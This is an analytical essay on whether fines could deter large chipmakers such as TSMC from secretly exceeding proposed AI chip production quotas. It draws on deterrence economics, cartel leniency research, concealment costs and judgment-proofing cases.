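# The judgment-proof problem in fining large chipmakers for quota violations

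## Production quotas for AI chips and how a fine is meant to deter

A production quota for AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, would legally limit how many a manufacturer may make in a given period. The limit could also apply to silicon wafers, the discs on which factories print many chips at once. Building a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, which makes them one of the few physical inputs to AI that a government could count. Supporters of a quota hope it would slow AI development or make a pause enforceable. But a quota would also make the chips scarce and expensive, so a manufacturer that secretly exceeded it could earn a great deal. Governments usually respond to profitable lawbreaking by companies with fines. The judgment-proof problem is that raising a fine beyond what the offender can pay adds no deterrence.

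No government has imposed a production quota on AI chips. Present rules govern who may buy the chips. A US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Under other American rules, chip plants may no longer rely on a customer's own statement of how powerful a design is (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). A manufacturer that obeys all these rules may still make as many chips as it can sell to permitted buyers.

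A production quota on AI chips does not look imminent. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a proposal from within the AI industry to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. Quotas are uncommon even among proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found production caps in two.

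There is a decent argument for including a production quota in an agreement to pause AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled such a pause between two rival countries, using invented but plausible numbers. In the model, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. For the country that is behind, that time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 months after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. A production quota would slow this growth in computing power, and a manufacturer that secretly broke the quota would speed it up again.

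### What the proposals contain

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs. To police the ban, its members would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and track each new chip from the factory to one of them.

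Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip plants, from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible or has not been set up, production would stop until the technical body is satisfied. The article's seventh paragraph adds an optional quota. The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may limit the total annual production of AI chips. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses, while preventing any country from stockpiling enough chips to quit the agreement and race ahead. Scher and colleagues give no number and leave open how the council would divide the total among manufacturers. If monitoring proved impossible, they see a ban on all new AI chips as the alternative.

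The draft sets out in detail how to handle breaches by states. A government suspected of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, which the host country must open within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, and recommend "protective actions", which go as far as sabotage and military strikes. Employees and suppliers who report violations get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum.

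The draft has much weaker provisions for companies. It requires each state to have an agency that penalises restricted research, including advances in chip fabrication, heavily enough to deter it, but has no matching clause for companies that make too many chips. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota by running its existing process for extra hours would therefore face whatever penalty national law happened to provide. For the most important manufacturer, that would be the law of Taiwan, which would not be a formal party. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

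The other proposal with a production cap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to fines. Under an international agreement, governments would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers. The proposal is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances, and on OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set level and would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which regulators would compare with factory output and shipping data. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to essential equipment and software. The paper does not discuss how large the fine should be. Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties out of their comparison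 and look only at technical means of enforcement.

### Who makes the chips, and what cheating would look like

A quota is conceivable because so few firms make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of them. It has no chip plants, so it orders from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run it. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, and its method has no rival at comparable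 scale.

Newcomers cannot easily enter the market. The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it infeasible, now or in the next few years, to build a plant for leading AI chips in secret, because such plants are so large and complex. Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC also make cutting-edge chips, and China is building its own supply chain, but China's output is still small. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates US production in 2026 at about 6.89 million chips, counted in units of Nvidia's B300. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Feith compares that estimate with 62,000 to 160,000 for China's Huawei. A 1 percent overrun in US production would be nearly 69,000 chips, more than the low estimate for Huawei's whole year.

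If nobody can hide a plant, a manufacturer that wants to break its quota has to do so in a plant the inspectors already know about. A covert wafer run is production above the quota that the manufacturer hides from inspectors. A foundry might, for example, record wafers of AI chips as wafers of smartphone chips, since some of the same processes make both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes cameras in the plants, interviews with staff and audits of inventory among the checks for unauthorised production. The finished chips are also easy to tell apart from phone chips. And a foundry cannot complete an AI chip alone, because the memory comes from another firm, which would have to join the scheme or be careless about where its product went.

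A quota creates an incentive to break it by raising the price of chips. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $8,000 without a quota. A quota then cuts supply, and the price rises to $20,000. The extra $12,000 is scarcity rent, the part of the price above cost that exists only because the quota limits supply. The profit on one more chip rises from $3,000 to $15,000, and secretly making a modest number of extra chips would barely lower the price as long as other producers comply. A stricter quota raises the rent and so strengthens the incentive to cheat. It is less clear how much of the rent a foundry such as TSMC would collect, since Nvidia sells the finished product. To get a share, TSMC would have to charge more per wafer or find a buyer outside the official channels.

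### When a fine deters

The standard way to think about such a temptation treats the company as a calculator. It compares the gain from a violation, G, with the fine, F, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, p. The fine deters only if

p × F ≥ G.

Here G is the violator's extra profit from the violation, and p is the chance that the violation is discovered and punished. If inspectors find half of all covert runs and prosecutors win half of the resulting cases, p is 25 percent.

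The American law professor John Coffee gave the textbook illustration in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). If a company expects to gain $1 million from an offence and has a 25 percent chance of being punished, a fine of $4 million cancels the expected gain, and the fine must be slightly larger to deter the offence. The break-even fine is the gain divided by the probability of punishment, so it rises quickly as punishment becomes less likely, reaching ten times the gain at a probability of 10 percent.

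The formula fits a company better than a person, though one can doubt that people in companies reason this way. For an individual, a conviction brings disgrace and perhaps prison on top of any fine. A company cannot go to prison and, in Coffee's view, is deterred less by disgrace, so the threat is mostly financial. He also thought that p is low for most corporate offences, because the victims often do not know they have been harmed. That seems to hold for a covert wafer run, since buyers of the extra chips have no reason to complain. Price-fixing, he argued, is easier to detect because it involves many firms and many people who could talk. A covert run would fall between a secret within one company and a conspiracy among several, depending on how much the memory makers and the buyers knew.

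The formula also assumes that the company can pay. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay a penalty in full. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from an offence with an 8 percent risk of punishment. Deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, but the company would lose only $10 million whether the fine were $12.5 million or $50 million. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the gain from an offence is large enough and the risk of punishment small enough.

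### Three limits on a fine

The size of a fine is limited by what the firm can pay, what the law allows, and what a court will impose. Many statutes set a maximum, such as the European Union's limit of 10 percent of a company's yearly sales. Coffee expected judges to be reluctant to impose very heavy fines, because shareholders and others who had no part in the offence would bear the cost. If the firm is a foundry that makes nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, those others might include much of the electronics industry.

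The lowest of these three amounts is the fine ceiling, and raising the other two does not increase deterrence unless the lowest also rises. Suppose the company in the first example could pay $50 million, the statute allows $3 million, and judges in practice impose no more than $2 million. The ceiling is then $2 million. A 25 percent risk of losing $2 million amounts to $500,000, half of what the company stands to gain, so it breaks the law. Raising the statutory maximum to $100 million would not change this, because judges would still stop at $2 million. If judges instead became willing to impose $4 million under the original statute, the fine would be capped at $3 million, which is still too little to deter the company at a 25 percent risk. The alternative is to raise p, the chance of punishment. With a $2 million ceiling, the fine deters once p reaches 50 percent, the gain divided by the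 ceiling.

No chip quota exists, so no company has been fined for breaking one. Any view of how such fines would work has to rely on evidence from other corporate offences, such as price-fixing by makers of chips and displays. The literature on those offences supports four positions. The most optimistic is that a fine will deter any company that weighs gains against penalties, if the authorities set it high enough given the chance of punishment. Economists who follow Steven Shavell's model of wrongdoers with limited assets argue that the necessary fine can exceed everything the company owns. Others expect the legal maximum to cap the fine far below what the company could pay. A fourth group would add other penalties, such as prison for managers or the loss of a licence, because they doubt that fines alone are enough. The positions differ on two questions of fact: how much a covert wafer run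 would earn compared with the chance of punishment, and how much authorities and courts have actually made large companies pay.

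## The case that a large enough fine will deter

The optimistic position rests on a model of crime by the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Becker then looked for the mix of policing and punishment that would cost society least, and wrote the total cost of crime as

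L = D + C + b × p × F × O.

D is the harm that offences do to others, less what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing them, where O is the number of offences, p is the share of them that ends in punishment, F is what each punishment costs the offender, and b converts that cost into a cost to society. If a prison term costs a prisoner the equivalent of $100,000 and the state spends another $60,000 on guards and buildings, b is 1.6. For a fine, b is about zero, because the state receives what the offender loses.

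Raising a fine costs a regulator much less than increasing inspections. Suppose a covert wafer run would earn a foundry $1 billion. The regulator could spend $400 million on inspections that give a 50 percent chance of punishment and threaten a fine of $2 billion, or spend $50 million for a 10 percent chance and threaten $10 billion. The expected fine is $1 billion either way, so both options equally deter a company that cares only about that average, but the second costs $350 million less. Becker concluded that if offenders think this way, society should push the probability of punishment close to zero and raise the fine to match.

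Becker's conclusion depends on how offenders feel about risk. It holds even more strongly if they dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge loss then worries them more than the expected loss would suggest. It fails if they enjoy risk, because they then respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker thought that American criminals enjoyed risk, citing estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven serious felonies. A large listed company is probably closer to neutral, because its shareholders can spread their money over many firms. Its managers may be more cautious, because each has only one job to lose.

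A chip quota would need more inspection than Becker's reasoning recommends, because under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would also rely on monitoring of the plants to learn whether the other side was keeping its word. They could not learn that from the size of a fine. This helps the case for fines, because if governments have to pay for thorough inspection anyway, the chance of detection, p, may already be high. At 50 percent, the fine needs to be only twice the gain.

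### Fines before prison

Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, extended the analysis to a state that can also use prison. Their rule is to raise the fine as far as is feasible before adding any prison term. For example, an offender who can pay $1.5 million might face a $1 million fine and a year in prison. The state can raise the fine by $500,000 and shorten the prison term just enough to keep the threat as strong as before. It then collects more money and spends less on prison. This trade is worth making until the offender has no more money or the prison term reaches zero.

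By this reasoning, imprisoning the managers of a foundry that could still pay a larger fine would be wasteful. Shavell also developed the model of wrongdoers with limited assets that economists more pessimistic about fines rely on. The two positions are consistent because the rule allows for a maximum fine and for offences that the maximum would not deter.

Economists who applied Becker's model to price-fixing were often less careful about that maximum. Werden and Simon (1987), who disagreed with them, report in *Why Price Fixers Should Go to Prison* that they generally concluded that the only punishment should be fines on companies. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving employers to discipline their own employees. A company that fears a large fine has good reason to supervise its staff, and it usually knows better than a court who could arrange a violation and what would stop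 them.

### Pricing a violation or forbidding it

A fine can aim to stop every violation or only those that do more harm than good. Becker had the second aim. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted" and counted the offender's gain as a benefit to society. If the fine equals the harm divided by p, the probability of punishment, offenders go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. William Landes applied this idea to competition law in *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* (1983). The fine then works like a price, and a company willing to pay it may break the rule.

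Wouter Wils, a competition lawyer at the European Commission, took the other side in *Optimal Antitrust Fines* (2006). He argued that because the law forbids price-fixing, the fine should exceed the gain, so that no company would choose to break the law and pay. Suppose again that a covert run would earn $1 billion, that officials value the harm at $300 million, and that the chance of punishment is 25 percent. A fine based on harm would be $1.2 billion, so the foundry would expect to pay $300 million on average and would go ahead. A fine based on the gain would have to be at least $4 billion to deter it.

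Robert Cooter suggested in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should set a price on an activity when they can measure its harm but do not know how much of it is best. They should instead forbid conduct and punish it when they know what they want people to do but cannot measure the harm of each violation. A chip quota fits the second description. Nobody can say confidently how much harm one extra AI chip does, but a government that adopts a quota has already decided how many chips there should be. If it let manufacturers pay to exceed that number, a country could still build up the stockpile that the quota is meant to prevent.

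So the fine for breaking a quota should be based on the violator's gain, as in the deterrence condition p × F ≥ G. Setting this fine takes less precision than setting a price, because an error in a price in either direction changes how much of the activity people choose. A prohibition only needs a fine above the threshold, so a regulator who is unsure of the gain can add a generous margin.

The margin has a drawback if companies can break the rule by accident. A foundry cannot predict exactly how many working chips it will get from each wafer. If it faced an enormous fine for making a few hundred chips too many, it would stay well below its quota, and the world would get fewer chips than the quota allowed. Legislators could reduce this problem by counting wafers instead of chips, or by letting a company that promptly reports an overrun subtract it from next year's allowance.

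### How large the fine would have to be

Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo, two Italian economists, calculated the minimum deterrent fine for a cartel in *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* (2005). They expressed it as a share of affected sales, which are the sales on which the cartel overcharged its customers. Let k be the overcharge as a fraction of the competitive price. A product that would sell for $100 under competition then sells for $100 × (1 + k), of which $100 × k is illegal profit. Illegal profit is thus a share k / (1 + k) of sales. Dividing by the chance of punishment gives the minimum fine:

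k / (p(1 + k)).

With an overcharge of 10 percent, a $100 product sells for $110, and the extra $10 is about 9 percent of sales. If the chance of punishment is 15 percent, the fine must be at least 61 percent of affected sales to deter. With an overcharge of 29 percent, the fine must be at least 150 percent.

The formula needs a small change for a covert wafer run. A cartel member gains only the overcharge, because it would have sold most of its goods anyway at a lower price. A foundry gains the whole margin over production cost, because it would not have made the extra chips if it had obeyed its quota. The invented chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000 under a quota, so the margin is $15,000. That makes k 300 percent of the production cost, and three-quarters of the revenue from each covert chip is gain. The table gives the minimum fine as a share of affected sales, which in this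 case includes only revenue from covert chips.

| Markup (k) | p = 15% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel, 10% | 61% | 30% | 18% |
| Cartel, 29% | 150% | 75% | 45% |
| Covert AI chips, 300% | 500% | 250% | 150% |

A fine of five times the covert revenue may still be small relative to the company's total revenue. If covert chips brought in 1 percent of a foundry's yearly revenue, the fine would be 5 percent. Cartels can be harder to deter with fines, because they often cover much of a company's business for years. Stephan (2006), in *The Bankruptcy Wildcard in Cartel Cases*, gives the example of a cartel whose illegal profits over its whole life equal 20 percent of one member's annual turnover. Even with a 30 percent chance of detection, deterring that company takes a fine of more than 60 percent of its annual turnover.

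This is probably the best argument for relying on fines against a chipmaker, but it works only if the covert run is small. If covert chips made up a tenth of the foundry's revenue, the fine would rise to half of its revenue. Inspectors would also have to prove how many chips the company had made, which is harder than showing that it cheated. If they could usually prove only half the covert output, the fine per proven chip would have to double.

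### Whether convicted companies could have paid

Some evidence suggests that many real offenders could pay fines as large as Becker's model requires. Craycraft, Craycraft and Gallo (1997) studied 386 firms that American courts convicted of price-fixing between 1955 and 1993. They compared the fines with seven accounting measures of what each firm could pay, ranging from funds from current operations to total equity, the point at which a fine would make the firm technically bankrupt. Most of the firms could pay the fines they received, and in many cases they could also have paid the much larger fine that would be optimal in Becker's model. Because the firms could pay easily, Craycraft and colleagues doubted that the actual fines were a sufficient deterrent, even in cases that the authorities detected.

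Stephan cites the same study for nearly the opposite point, that optimal fines would do lasting damage to firms or bankrupt them. Both readings have some support, since many of the firms could have paid, but by no means all. The study is better evidence that courts could have imposed much larger fines than that they could always have imposed fines large enough to deter. Its findings may also apply more to large companies than to small ones, because the comparison requires detailed accounts. That limitation matters less for chipmakers, which are large and publish their accounts, than it would for ordinary price-fixers.

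Continued price-fixing does not refute the view that a large enough fine will deter, either. Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, found that American penalties still left collusion profitable. Becker's model predicts that companies weighing gains against penalties would go on colluding under those conditions. The finding counts against existing fines but leaves open what much larger ones would achieve.

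### Paying conspirators to betray each other

Buccirossi and Spagnolo thought the fines in their own formula were far too high for a country that makes good use of informers. The formula treats a cartel as a single calculating company, when it is an agreement among several companies that do not trust each other. A cartel survives only if it is profitable for every member after fines, and if each member expects to lose more from the others' retaliation than it could gain by secretly undercutting them. An authority can weaken this second condition by making betrayal more profitable.

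One study simulated a policy under which the first company to report a cartel would pay no fine and receive a cash reward, while companies that had undercut the cartel would pay less than those that had stuck to it. The fine needed for deterrence fell to less than a tenth of the level in Becker's model, and the study saw no need for prison. For a cartel with a 10 percent overcharge, the fine would be roughly 6 percent of affected sales instead of 61 percent.

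A made-up cartel of four companies, much simpler than the simulation, shows how such a small fine could work. Each member expects to earn $50 million by staying in. With a 15 percent chance of punishment, Becker's approach calls for a fine of $333 million each. Suppose instead that the first member to report gets immunity and collects the other three's fines. Fines of only $20 million each would then give a reward of $60 million, more than the cartel is worth to any member. Each member knows that the other three have the same offer, so they would be foolish to form the cartel.

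Stephan doubts that governments would adopt such a policy. Voters and politicians may dislike paying lawbreakers, and the reward would give the recipient an unfair advantage over its competitors. Discounts for disloyal members would be hard to administer because every member would claim to have cheated its partners, and the cartel might end soon after the first betrayal. The remaining members would also destroy evidence as soon as they noticed one had defected.

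Large fines still matter under the more common policy of offering immunity without a reward. Immunity is worth little if the fine is low, and Stephan argues that companies will then keep colluding until investigators arrive. His earlier study of European cases found that most cartels exposed under such a policy had already failed or were international cartels that American authorities had prosecuted first. Higher fines can therefore raise the chance of detection as well as the cost of being caught. Buccirossi and Spagnolo themselves accepted that European and American fines needed to rise substantially.

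### One foundry with many insiders

The result applies only partly to a single foundry that breaks its quota, because the foundry has no fellow conspirators who share the profits and could each gain by confessing first. But a reward could tempt any of its employees or suppliers to report it. The protection and asylum that Scher and colleagues propose for informers would make reporting safer, and an informer could tell regulators which production records to check.

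Rewarding employees who report violations would make it expensive for a foundry to buy their silence. Suppose the fine for a covert run is $2 billion and the law gives a tenth of it to the person who reports. Any insider with good evidence could then earn $200 million. To match that offer for 30 insiders, the foundry would have to pay $6 billion, far more than a run worth $1 billion could support.

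Real employees are less calculating than this. They may be loyal to the company, afraid of losing their careers, or convinced that the quota harms their country. Many would not know that there was anything to report, such as a technician who processes wafers labelled as smartphone chips. Secrecy is harder to keep later in production, because the staff who test and package the finished products can see what kind of chips they are.

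Another reason insiders cannot reduce the necessary fine as much as Buccirossi and Spagnolo's policy does is that an employee's report works by raising p, which cannot exceed 100 percent. If p starts at 15 percent, even certain punishment would only cut the fine to 15 percent of the original. A more realistic rise to 60 percent would cut it to a quarter. Buccirossi and Spagnolo's policy cuts it to less than a tenth because the members stop trusting each other and their agreement falls apart. A foundry's management can carry on without trusting its technicians, as long as few of them understand the whole operation. Payments for silence would reduce the foundry's gain and so lower the necessary fine further, but by an amount that is hard to predict.

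The cartel result becomes more relevant if another company knowingly takes part. A large covert run would need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, and a memory maker that knew where its product was going would be in much the same position as a cartel member. A quota law could offer it immunity and a reward for reporting the foundry first. Samsung, a memory maker that also competes with TSMC as a foundry, would have an additional reason to accept. But a memory maker that relies on TSMC to package its memory with Nvidia's processors might hesitate to report it. The foundry could also hide the run from its suppliers by ordering memory for its legal output and diverting some of it, though only as much as it could take without leaving legal chips unfinished.

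### Spending on concealment

A higher fine also gives a violator more reason to hide the violation. Stephan, citing work by Kobayashi, notes that very high fines may lead companies already in a cartel to spend excessively on avoiding them. Arun Malik showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that the best fine may be below the maximum if offenders can pay to lower their chance of punishment. Becker's advice to keep raising the fine while cutting back on inspection assumes that the regulator controls the chance of punishment, but the offender controls part of it.

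Suppose that a covert run would earn a foundry $100 million and carry a 25 percent chance of punishment, which the foundry could lower to 10 percent by spending $50 million on falsifying its records. If the fine is $300 million, the foundry expects to lose $75 million without concealment and $80 million with it, so it makes the chips and doesn't pay to hide them. If the fine is $450 million, concealment lowers the expected cost from $112.5 million to $95 million. That is still less than the run would earn, so the foundry makes the chips anyway, but now with only a 10 percent chance of being punished.

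Raising the fine by half makes the outcome worse in this example. The foundry still breaks the quota, inspectors are less likely to find out, and a rival government has less reason to trust the agreement. The fine deters only once it reaches $500 million, when the $50 million the foundry spends on concealment and the expected fine of $50 million together equal its gain from breaking the quota. If the foundry couldn't conceal the violation, a fine of $400 million would be enough.

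Concealment weakens the case for large fines but does not overturn it. A higher fine still makes the violation more expensive, because the company has to pay to hide it better and still runs some risk of being caught. But each additional dollar of fine deters less once the chance of punishment has fallen. Becker noted that judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, which lowers the chance of punishment even if the offender does nothing to hide the violation.

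For chips, the cost of concealment depends largely on how production is monitored, which governments can influence. A company can alter its own records fairly cheaply, but making them agree with a tamper-proof ledger, camera footage and a memory supplier's deliveries is much harder. If such checks doubled the cost of concealment in the example to $100 million, a fine of $450 million would deter the run. Hiding the run would cost $100 million and reduce the expected fine by only $67.5 million, so the foundry would not hide it, and the expected fine of $112.5 million would exceed its gain.

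## The case that a firm cannot pay a large enough fine

A fine of $450 million deters a foundry only if the foundry has $450 million to lose. Coffee made this point about corporate crime, and economists soon formalized it for accidents, where the damage can easily exceed everything the responsible person owns.

### Why limited assets weaken the threat

Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, modelled uninsured people who might injure others and who care only about their average losses. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added people who dislike risk and can insure against it. In his basic example, a person with $30,000 in assets causes an accident and owes $100,000. The victim can collect only $30,000, so the person treats the $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

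In the model, x is the cost of the care a person takes, in effort rather than money, and a(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care. H is the harm an accident does, and y is the person's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, but each addition helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the combined cost of care and accidents:

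x + a(x) × H.

Someone who has to pay for any accident, but owns less than H, minimises a smaller sum (if neutral about risk):

x + a(x) × y.

A person whose assets are worth less than the harm an accident would cause has less to gain from preventing it than society does, and so takes too little care. People take no care if their assets are below a low threshold, and take more care as their wealth rises above it.

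A precaution that takes $2,000 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 5 percent is worth taking, because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But a person with only $30,000 will not take it, because it reduces their expected payment by only $1,500. That person may also take part in activities that cost society more than they earn. If an activity with the same accident risk earns $5,000, the person will go ahead because they expect to pay only $3,000 for accidents, although the activity would cost society $7,000 even with the precaution. Shavell's larger-scale example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

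People in this position have little reason to insure themselves either. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise bear.

The threat of liability works better if people are liable only when they have been careless, because taking the precaution then removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. For the person with $30,000, the precaution costs $2,000 and saves $3,000. Anyone with more than $20,000 would take it, whereas only those with more than $40,000 would if people were liable for every accident.

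A fine for breaking a quota has the same advantage, because a foundry that stays within its quota owes nothing. But obeying means giving up the gain from extra chips, and if that gain is large enough, limited assets are still a problem. With A for the most that the company can pay, the deterrence condition becomes

p × min(F, A) ≥ G,

where min(F, A) is the smaller of the fine and the company's means. If the chance of punishment is below G / A, no fine is large enough.

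### The deterrence trap

In Coffee's example of a company worth $10 million and a crime worth $1 million, G / A is 10 percent. He called the problem that arises when the chance of punishment is below that level the deterrence trap, and he expected real companies to fall into it. He thought some crimes could realistically earn $10 million or more with less than a 10 percent risk of punishment. Deterring them would take fines of over $100 million, which he believed few companies, if any, could pay.

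That figure is out of date, since a large chipmaker could pay $100 million without much difficulty, but the ratio still holds. At a 10 percent risk of punishment, no fine will deter a company worth $100 billion from a violation worth more than $10 billion.

A company can pay more than the cash it holds, because it can borrow or pay in instalments. Coffee doubted that either would help much. Banks would be reluctant to lend large sums to a newly convicted company, especially if victims might sue it next and investigators might uncover more. Instalments without interest reduce the value of the fine. A $100 million fine paid in ten equal yearly instalments, starting in a year, is worth only about $67 million today at an interest rate of 8 percent. A court can add interest, but the company then needs as much wealth as if it had paid at once.

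Instalments are more useful for a company that is rich but short of cash. Much of a foundry's wealth is in plants it could not sell quickly and profits it expects to earn over many years. Spreading a fine over ten years would let a court take part of those profits without closing the plants. The court still could not take more than the company is worth, because that value already includes its expected profits.

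If the fine needed to deter a company is more than it can pay, the case for leaving the discipline of managers to their employer also fails. As Coffee pointed out, a company that does not fear the penalty will not watch its managers closely.

### Large violations and small ones

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, criticised earlier economists for treating a low chance of punishment and an inability to pay as the same thing. Both reduce what an offender expects to lose. A low chance of punishment reduces the expected cost of every fine in the same proportion, so a regulator can compensate by multiplying the fine. Limited assets have no effect on fines the company can afford, but they cap what it can pay, so multiplying the fine cannot compensate for them.

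When a foundry chooses how many covert chips to make, a fine per chip stops deterring additional chips once the total reaches the most the foundry can pay. Suppose the fine is $50,000 per chip, the chance of punishment is 40 percent, and the foundry can pay at most $5 billion. Each chip brings a gain of $15,000 and an expected fine of $20,000, so a small run loses money on average. But the total fine reaches $5 billion at 100,000 chips, so the expected fine never exceeds $2 billion, and a run of more than about 133,000 chips is profitable on average.

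A fine like this would deter small violations but leave the largest ones profitable, and those are the ones a government worried about secret stockpiles would most want to prevent. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because a large production run is harder to hide than a small one and selling so many extra chips could lower their price. A regulator would still need to concentrate inspections on large diversions of wafers, where the fine is least effective.

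### How often the fine would exceed the company's means

Wils made a rough estimate of the fine needed to deter price-fixing. If a cartel raises a member's profit by 5 percent of sales for five years, the member gains a quarter of one year's sales. If authorities punish one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain, or over 250 percent of annual sales in the product. A company that sold only that product and normally earned 10 percent on its sales would need 25 years of profit to pay it. Werden and Simon had already argued in 1987 that deterrent fines for price-fixing would often be more than a company could pay, which was one of their reasons for favouring prison.

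These figures are less alarming for a company with many products. If the cartel covered only 4 percent of its sales, the same fine would be 10 percent of its total annual sales, which would hurt but which a healthy company could pay. The calculation is therefore a strong objection to relying on fines for specialised companies, but a much weaker objection to fining conglomerates.

Covert chips may be only part of what a foundry makes. Suppose they bring in a tenth of its revenue, and three-quarters of that is gain. The foundry then gains 7.5 percent of its annual revenue each year, or 37.5 percent over five years. If the chance of ever being punished is 10 percent, the fine has to be 375 percent of annual revenue to offset that gain, which hardly any company could pay.

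The required fine is much smaller if the 10 percent is the chance of punishment in each year and discovery ends the run of violations. The foundry then weighs one year's gain against that year's risk, and a fine of 75 percent of annual revenue is enough to deter it. Regular inspections of a known plant are closer to this case than to that of a secret cartel that investigators may never hear of. But a fine that large would still ruin a chipmaker with thin profits or heavy debts.

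### How companies put their assets out of reach

A company's owners can decide how much to leave in it, although the argument so far has treated its assets as fixed. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that companies can exploit their inability to pay. In its model, a company that a large accident could bankrupt pays out its profits to shareholders immediately, so that it has less to lose if the accident happens.

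Van 't Veld and colleagues argued that every dollar a company at risk of bankruptcy spends on care costs its owners a full dollar, because they could have taken it as dividends instead. They were replying to economists who thought that the risk of bankruptcy might make companies too careful. Those economists reasoned that safety is cheap for such a company, because it would lose the money anyway after a bad accident. Their reasoning would also make concealment cheap for a foundry that expected discovery to ruin it.

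Debt can serve the same purpose. Secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, generally collect from those assets before a company's other creditors. If a foundry with plants worth $10 billion borrows $8 billion against them and pays the money to its shareholders, only $2 billion remains for a government trying to collect a fine. Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier modelled this tactic in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008). In their model, an entrepreneur raises money for a business that may harm bystanders, uses secured debt to keep assets from the victims, and borrows more than is good for society. Letting victims collect before the lenders would prevent the excessive borrowing, but Che and Spier found that it would also weaken the entrepreneur's incentive to take care.

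A company can also give its risky work to a business that owns very little. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in the United States by running a regression on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, a period in which liability rules changed. They studied workplace hazards that cause disease only many years later, which gives a company plenty of time to move the dangerous tasks elsewhere. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries, and concluded that moving hazardous work out of large companies might be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, since new small firms may have had other reasons to enter.

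Oil shipping is a more direct example. In 1990 the US Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues describe how some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into single-ship companies, so that a claim against one would not endanger the rest. Such companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Figures for only two years cannot show how much of that increase was due to the Act, and some of it may well have come before it.

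The larger companies reacted differently because they had the most to lose from unlimited liability. Shell, Elf Aquitaine and the Danish shipping group A.P. Moeller said they would reduce oil shipments to the United States in their own vessels. Such fears created business for people with less to lose, such as a Texas trader who offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

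The best-known American case involves Kepone, a pesticide. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed over production to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Both companies discharged Kepone illegally into the James River in Virginia. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when it was worth $32. Life Sciences never paid the fine. Allied had its own "$20 million ordeal" over Kepone, according to a *Fortune* article cited by Coffee.

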